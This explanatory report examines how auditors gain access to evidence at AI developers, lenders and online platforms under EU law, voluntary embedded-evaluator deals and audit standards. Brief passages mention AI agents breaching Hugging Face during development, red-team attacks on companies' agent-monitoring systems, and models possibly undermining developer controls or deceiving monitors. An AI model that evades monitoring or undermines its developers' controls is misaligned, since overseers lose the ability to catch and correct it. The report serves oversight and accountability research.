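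Under a separate rule, platforms must let qualifying researchers, including those from non-profit organizations, study public data without going through the full vetting process. The European Commission enforced this rule in its first non-compliance decision under the Act. On December 5, 2025, it fined X, formerly Twitter, a total of €120 million for three breaches, one of which was obstructing researchers. X's terms of service banned them from collecting public data independently, including by scraping, and its official access process put unnecessary barriers in their way. The other two breaches concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its public database of advertisements.

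A ban on scraping blocks independent data collection, one of the few ways to check whether a platform's official, curated data is accurate. But the Commission had opened the case in December 2023, so a researcher with a two-year grant might have finished before it issued the decision. The case also concerned public posts, not internal records. In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were making it too hard to request public data, often leaving researchers with partial or unreliable records.

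None of this helps the lender's auditor, because a bank or loan company isn't an online platform.

### Data access under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act does cover the lender, because it classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with hiring tools and several other uses. The developer of such a system must give the supervising authority full access, remotely where appropriate, to the data used to train and test it. The developer must also give the authority full access to its documentation. The authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to check compliance and has already found that the data, documents and tests are not enough.

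An authority needs the system's logs to see what happened to applicants, because training and test data do not record it. A developer might train a lending model on 50,000 old loans and test it on another 10,000, and an authority could find no fault in either set even though the lender refuses too many people in group B. The developer must provide the logs on a reasoned request, but only if it controls them. If the lender bought its model from another company, the logs may be on the lender's computers, and the authority would have to ask the lender, which must cooperate.

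These powers belong to public authorities. A journalist or campaign group has no equivalent right, and an auditor the lender hires gets only the access its contract provides.

European privacy law strictly limits the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use it to find and correct bias, but only if they can't do so effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". They have to keep it secure, record why they needed it and delete it afterwards. The law doesn't class sex or age as sensitive, so developers don't need the exception to compare women and men.

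The Oxford results suggest that a developer measuring an ethnic gap would often have a good case for using real records. Noisy totals were much more accurate than synthetic records, and calculating them requires processing the real ones. But the exception doesn't solve the outside auditor's problem, because it also bans the developer from sharing the sensitive data with other parties. The auditor may have to ask the developer for group totals and find another way to check them.

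The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Until December 2027, an authority can't hold the lender to those rules, so the right to inspect the lender's training data has little practical value.

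The draft of the amendment published by the Commission in November 2025 also proposed extending the exception for sensitive data to other AI systems and to companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. The second change would matter to a lender that wanted to check a purchased model on its own customers.

Under different provisions, which cover general-purpose models, the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the developer hasn't provided enough information, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model through an interface or by other means, including the source code. The Commission's authority backs these experts' requests, unlike those of evaluators who work under voluntary agreements.

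### What AI companies have agreed to

Outside auditors have gained their deepest access to the largest AI models mainly through voluntary agreements. Four arrangements between October 2025 and late 2026 differ a good deal in how much control the company kept.

| Arrangement | Who chose the material | Who could ask for more | Who could redact or delay | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | METR, through follow-up questions | Anthropic could redact | Either side, since the reviews were voluntary |
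| METR's Frontier Risk Report | The companies, in a process worked out with METR | METR, but each company decided | Each company could redact information about itself, but none could block the report | Any company, silently, until it approved what METR could disclose |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | METR, within the internal tools it can use | METR, by asking staff directly | Anthropic can redact within set categories | It rests on Anthropic's public pledges |
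| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI and each assessor agreed on the scope | The assessor, but OpenAI decides | OpenAI can request redactions and delays | The pilots have fixed terms, such as six weeks or four months |

METR's *Updates* list five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose low risk in some respect, so it chooses the argument and the evidence. METR then sees a fuller version than the public does and can ask questions about it. In the 2025 review, METR got more evidence this way, in writing and in conversation, and Anthropic revised its report as a result.

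According to the March 2026 review, METR (2026) received the unredacted text of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. METR later explained that it had received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Such a review can find faults in the material the company provides. In May 2026, METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. It also found the survey too weak to support the report's conclusion, though it agreed with that conclusion based on other evidence, including its own tests. But questioning the survey won't necessarily lead METR to an internal document that the report never mentions.

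The next report, in August 2026, shows why seeing the private version can matter so much. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much lower factor, such as 1.3.

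METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR would have had much less basis for that disagreement without the private version of the report.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including the models' full written reasoning, and information about how the company's staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which non-public details could appear in the public one. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, although some of METR's earlier agreements had included that right.

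Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing until it approved its disclosures. This is selection by the auditee, applied to whole companies. If six companies joined such an exercise and the two with the worst results dropped out, the published report would cover four, and readers would have no reason to suspect there had been others.

METR was unusually frank that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and its later decisions. It seldom challenged redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider central. A financial auditor who depends on a client's fees faces similar pressure, but that client still has to find an auditor, whereas an AI company that falls out with METR can go without one.

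### From scheduled reviews to working inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR researchers nearly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence about safety is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so the company wants outsiders to examine it and report their conclusions.

According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model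 architecture. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, but it can't reveal the redacted content.

METR published another assessment of Anthropic a few weeks later, but under broader redaction rights. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the work, which began in August. Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

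Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's judgment of what it contains.

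Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, has asked Anthropic to give the committee the full report in confidence. His letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asks for it by December 11. The company had refused an earlier request because the material was commercially sensitive. Byrne accepts that as a reason not to publish the material, but not as a reason to withhold it from the committee. His argument is sound as far as confidentiality goes, since a small group can read the material without publishing it, as METR's staff did.

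OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, names METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests and a large number of past transcripts. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also had to approve the staff Transluce sent, and Transluce notes that they do not have employee-like access.

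OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

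Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

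Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

### Which auditors can find what the company left out?

An auditor is most likely to discover missing evidence by looking around and talking to people. For example, comparing a lender's log with the credit bureau's records can't reveal an automatic filter that rejects people before the credit check. An auditor working on site in the lending department might hear about the filter in a meeting or find it in a list of software, but one who can only send written requests would have to suspect it exists before asking about it.

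METR's position inside Anthropic is the best of the company arrangements in this respect, because hiding a problem from people who work in the same building takes more effort than leaving a page out of a report. METR's researchers don't need a separate agreement for each document, and they can follow up on something a colleague mentions. They may still miss anything their tools can't access, and Anthropic's staff may be more careful around them than around real colleagues.

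Two shorter exercises suggest that outsiders working inside a company can find problems its own staff have missed. METR's *Updates* describe how a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, did the same at OpenAI with similar results. The companies wanted to know about these faults, so the exercises are weaker evidence of what an auditor could find if a company were trying to hide something.

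METR's new project at OpenAI lets it set its own priorities within a single training run, the company's largest of its kind, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. METR can sample transcripts, monitoring records and versions of the model from different stages of training. It might find a problem that OpenAI had missed, but it could not tell from this access whether other training runs had worse problems.

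Apollo may hear about problems that it can't fully report. If an OpenAI employee mentioned a failed safety test and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo would have to find the records itself or tell readers only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Readers of Transluce's list of refusals can likewise see that information is missing, but not what it is. Reporting a refusal is still much better than saying nothing, because readers can then ask why the company refused.

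The scheduled reviews depend more on the auditor thinking of the right questions. METR could ask Anthropic about anything in its risk reports. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR had extensive access to models and could test them for faults that the companies had not described. It was less likely to discover an undisclosed problem in a company's procedures, and a company worried about such a discovery could have withdrawn.

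Auditors can also miss problems when they get access too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Tests of that version could not have caught problems like the agents' breach of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who stays throughout training can see earlier versions, but one who visits for six weeks mainly sees what happens during the visit and any records the company provides.

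European platform auditors have a stronger right to evidence than any of these evaluators, since a platform that withholds relevant data breaks the law. But they often don't know the company's systems well. METR's researchers use the internal tools every day, while an outside firm on an annual audit may not know which records to demand. Auditors would be most effective with both a legal right to all relevant evidence and enough time inside the company to learn what exists. European authorities will come closer to having both for lenders and employers once the high-risk rules apply, if they have enough staff to use their powers.

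Financial ties could also make this kind of access less useful. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. An evaluator that wants to protect a large business relationship has a reason to be less thorough, even if it has full access.

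Auditors need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly prove or disprove, and that there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Under these conditions, an auditor can read every file and still have only an opinion that outsiders can't test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and let evaluators try to verify or refute them. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine the claim that models have not tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use. A single confirmed case would disprove that claim, but to support it, Apollo would need to know how much of the internal use its records cover.

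## What should an audit report claim when access was limited?

Almost every auditor described so far saw only part of the system they had to report on. Financial auditors have long had rules for this, including when to refuse to give an opinion. Auditors working under the EU's Digital Services Act have borrowed these rules, with mixed results.

### How financial auditors report missing evidence

The auditor and client agree beforehand how much confidence the audit should provide. Reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence, and the auditor can state a conclusion directly. Limited assurance takes less work, and the auditor reports only that nothing they found suggested a problem. The lender's auditor might write "the approval ratio was above 0.8" under reasonable assurance and "we found no sign that the ratio was below 0.8" under limited assurance.

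Even limited assurance, a weaker statement, needs enough evidence, so switching to it doesn't solve the problem when a client withholds records. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish version of an international standard, requires a modified opinion if the auditor finds that the accounts are materially wrong or can't get enough evidence to conclude that they are free from material errors. An error is material if it could affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts.

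According to XRB, New Zealand's standard setter, the type of opinion depends on which situation applies and whether the effects are pervasive. Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond particular items, involve a substantial part of the accounts, or are fundamental to understanding the accounts.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found errors | Qualified opinion: the accounts are sound "except for" these items | Adverse opinion: the accounts are wrong |
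| The auditor lacked evidence | Qualified opinion: sound "except for" what the auditor could not check | Disclaimer: no opinion |

When evidence is missing, the auditor has to consider what it might have shown. *SA 705 (Revised)*, the Indian version of the international auditing standard ISA 705, allows a qualified opinion if the effects of any undetected errors "could be material but not pervasive".

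Suppose an auditor sees all but 50 of the lender's 5,000 applications in each group and finds approval rates of 60 percent in group A and 58 percent in group B. Even if the lender approved all the missing applicants in group A and refused all those in group B, the ratio of group B's rate to group A's would be 0.95. The missing applications can't change the result of the 0.8 test, so the auditor can give a clean opinion. If the audit also covers refusal letters and the lender withholds them, the auditor can qualify the opinion on that point alone. But if the lender withholds 8,000 of the 10,000 applications from an audit of approval rates, the auditor should disclaim an opinion.

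Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite the international standard as a precedent, but the standard is milder because it requires evidence of errors for an adverse opinion. A lender that refuses access loses its clean opinion, but the refusal doesn't entitle the auditor to report that the lender discriminates.

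### Opinions under the Digital Services Act

Audits under the Digital Services Act must provide reasonable assurance. For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion must explain why, but there is no standard label for that outcome.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports from the second round of audits. KPMG performs some of these audits. Auditors gave 19 platforms a negative overall opinion, and gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion because of the number of open European Commission investigations.

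With so many negative opinions, the overall label is a poor guide to how well a platform did. In Zalando's *Independent Practitioner's Assurance Report*, Deloitte reached 71 positive conclusions about the online fashion retailer and four negative ones, which required a negative overall opinion. A financial auditor would call this a qualified opinion.

Deloitte also recorded 19 disclaimers, because nothing had happened during the year to test those obligations. KPMG describes the reason as insufficient evidence, which could wrongly suggest that Zalando had withheld something. It is more worrying that Deloitte could not find a second dataset to confirm that some of the data was complete. Readers need to know which positive conclusions depend on that data, since a missing record could show a breach.

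KPMG reports that 79 percent of conclusions on individual obligations were positive, up from 72 percent in the first round, and that negative conclusions fell from 11 to 6 percent. In both rounds, the shares for the three permitted labels add up to 100 percent, so the figures appear to leave out obligations without a conclusion. If so, replacing a negative conclusion with no conclusion raises the positive share, even if the platform has changed nothing. Two audits of X show how that can happen.

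### Two audits of X

The consulting firm FTI carried out the first audit, published as X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). One obligation was to handle reports of illegal content in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective way. FTI asked for a list and samples of the policies that X's staff apply to reported posts. X refused, claiming legal privilege, and described its process instead. The description seemed to meet the requirement, but FTI could not test it and recorded "No Conclusion".

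This entry is a good model because the reader learns what the auditor requested, why the company refused and what it offered instead. FTI could have recommended that X supply the policies in confidence, but it made no recommendation.

BDO, the next auditor, also reached no conclusion on this obligation in *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), but for a different reason. The Commission had opened formal proceedings on this and nine other obligations, and BDO did not have enough documentation of the Commission's reasons. BDO said this was beyond X's control.

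BDO's audit of X covered 75 obligations. BDO reached a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51 of them, and another 10 were under investigation. The other 14 had not come up during the period, so BDO assessed only how X had designed its processes for them. One of the 14 was the duty to suspend users who frequently post plainly illegal content. X's management confirmed that there had been no such cases, but on a platform of that size, an auditor should test that claim.

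BDO's overall opinion was "Negative (Qualified)", although it had reached no negative conclusion on any obligation. It said the result would have been "positive with comments" without the 10 gaps. FTI also gave a negative overall opinion, but it did so because it had found breaches. A reader who saw only the word "negative" could not tell whether the auditor had lacked evidence or found a breach.

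*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) explains that BDO was following guidance from an industry group whose members also include EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors to withhold many conclusions on obligations under investigation, because the Commission may have evidence the auditors have not seen. In the first round of audits, four platforms received disclaimers on their duties to assess and reduce risks to society.

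Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that the law does not let auditors withhold a conclusion because an investigation is open. He notes that EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, while stating that Meta had "cooperated fully". His objection is convincing, because someone else might always have evidence the auditor lacks. The auditor could state what their own evidence supports and mention the investigation. FTI did reach conclusions on X's risk duties despite an open investigation, and some were negative.

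X did not act on FTI's recommendations about those duties, and then hired BDO. Albert suspects that X wanted an auditor it could expect to withhold judgment. The change alone doesn't prove this, and some other EU rules require companies to rotate auditors. But only two of the 19 platforms with two rounds of reports had switched auditors.

Positive audit conclusions can also mean less than they appear to. Holznagel reports that EY's criteria included Facebook's own definitions, such as 72 hours for "timely" complaint handling. In its audit of YouTube, EY gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, caution that the reports don't address whether platforms are keeping users safe.

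### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI. Each level describes how confident an auditor can be, given their time and access.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, some internal information | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
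| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Some access to model internals, samples of logs, internal documents, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed systems | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

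At AAL-1, auditors mostly trust what the company provides. At AAL-2, they should be able to catch a company that shows only its favorable test results, partly by repeating a sample of its tests. But they still assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Auditors try to detect deliberate deception only at the two higher levels.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's recent work inside Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and access to internal documents. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but Brundage and colleagues estimated that with heavy investment AAL-3 could become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

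Cost is an obvious objection, though the estimates are very uncertain. A million dollars may be reasonable for a company whose models could help with cyberattacks, but not for a small lender. A random sample of the lender's log could give its auditor much of what they need for a fraction of that price. Several of the proposal's authors also have a stake in it, since they work for organizations that evaluate AI systems.

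Another problem is that the auditee usually pays for the audit. The proposal requires another source of funding at AAL-3, but not at the lower levels, where nearly all audits will take place for now. At those levels, it relies on safeguards such as disclosing financial ties and waiting periods before staff move between auditor and auditee. Neither would stop a company from replacing a critical auditor, as X was free to do. Appointing auditors for a fixed term of several years would make replacing them harder.

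People may also mistake the level for a safety rating. A company could advertise an "AAL-3 audit" even if the auditor found its safeguards very poor. A single level can also hide uneven access. If the lender let an auditor examine every part of its model but supplied only synthetic applicants, the auditor could be confident about how the model works but not about how it treats customers. An audit report should therefore give the level for each claim, next to the finding.

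Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for AAL-1 is suitably modest. It begins with the length of the evaluation and the auditors' access ("Within our three-week evaluation using API access"), then reports no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

### What a redaction statement covers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* opens with a "redaction summary statement", in which METR states that the companies redacted nothing "that was important to our conclusions" except where the report notes otherwise. Every audit report with redactions should have a statement like this, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the missing passages matter.

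A reader who trusts METR's judgment can infer that the unmarked redactions would not have changed its conclusions. But the statement covers only information that METR saw and then had to leave out, not anything the companies never provided or any company that withdrew.

The redacted material may also have been useful for other purposes. METR says in a footnote that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not "qualify" the statement because of this. It noted a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgment.

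Suppose the lender's approval ratio is 0.97 overall but 0.72 among people who apply by phone, and the lender has the second figure redacted. The auditor could truthfully write that no redaction affected the conclusion about the overall ratio, even though the missing figure would matter much more to someone applying by phone.

A fuller statement would give the number of redactions, their subjects, who requested them and which ones the auditor disputed. It would separately list the evidence the auditor asked for but never received. METR's October assessment of Anthropic, with its table of evidence, came closer.

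### Three conclusions from the same result

Suppose again that the lender's auditor has 1,000 applications from each group, with approval rates of 60 and 58 percent, a ratio of 0.97.

If the auditor drew them at random from the lender's log, the report could say:

> The ratio of approval rates in the lender's log for 2025 was above 0.8. The auditor concludes this with reasonable assurance from a random sample of 2,000 of the 10,000 applications, in which the ratio was 0.97, with a 95 percent interval from 0.90 to 1.04. The conclusion does not cover later decisions or anyone the lender turned away before logging an application.

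This conclusion covers only the applications in the log. To extend it to everyone for whom the lender requested a credit report, the auditor could pick 100 names at random from the credit bureau's list of those people and look for them in the log. If all 100 are there, the log is probably missing no more than about 3 percent of the people on the list, or about 300 applications. Even if all 300 came from group B and were refused, the lower end of the interval would fall only from 0.90 to about 0.85.

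If the lender picked the applications, the report should say much less:

> The auditor gives no conclusion on whether the lender's ratio for 2025 was above 0.8. The lender chose 2,000 of its 10,000 applications, did not explain how, and refused a request for a random sample of the rest. The ratio in the 2,000 it chose was 0.97.

The refusal to conclude comes first because the lender will want to quote the 0.97. This report still contains a fact about 2,000 real people, which is more than the auditor could offer if the applications were synthetic:

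> The auditor gives no conclusion on how the lender treats real applicants. The lender supplied 2,000 artificial applications generated by a statistical model fitted to its 2025 log, and no real records to compare them with. The lender's system approved artificial applicants from the two groups at similar rates (a ratio of 0.97).

If the lender also supplied noisy totals from its full log, the auditor could report the ratio based on those totals and say that the lender calculated the totals.

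The lender in the running example has a true ratio of 0.75, so only the first conclusion would be false. But a random sample from the lender's log would almost never have a ratio of 0.97.

### What every report should disclose

Readers can judge these conclusions only if they know how the evidence reached the auditor. Every report should state:

- who selected the records or test cases, how, and whether the company could have predicted the choice;
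- how many records they came from, over what period, and how the auditor checked that the full set was complete;
- what the auditor asked for and did not get, the company's reason, and anything it offered instead;
- how the company made any synthetic data, including the generator, any privacy budget and how many versions it produced before choosing one;
- how closely the synthetic data matched real records, especially on differences between groups, and who made that comparison;
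- who defined the standard, particularly if terms such as "timely" have the company's own meaning;
- which version of the system the auditor examined, and what changes would make the findings out of date;
- who paid, who saw drafts, and who could remove or change text, with the number of changes they required.

Most of this would fit on a page, and the auditor will already know nearly all of it. Some of it may embarrass the company, especially the list of refused requests, so the auditor should secure the right to publish these details before starting work. Otherwise, the company may be able to redact that list.
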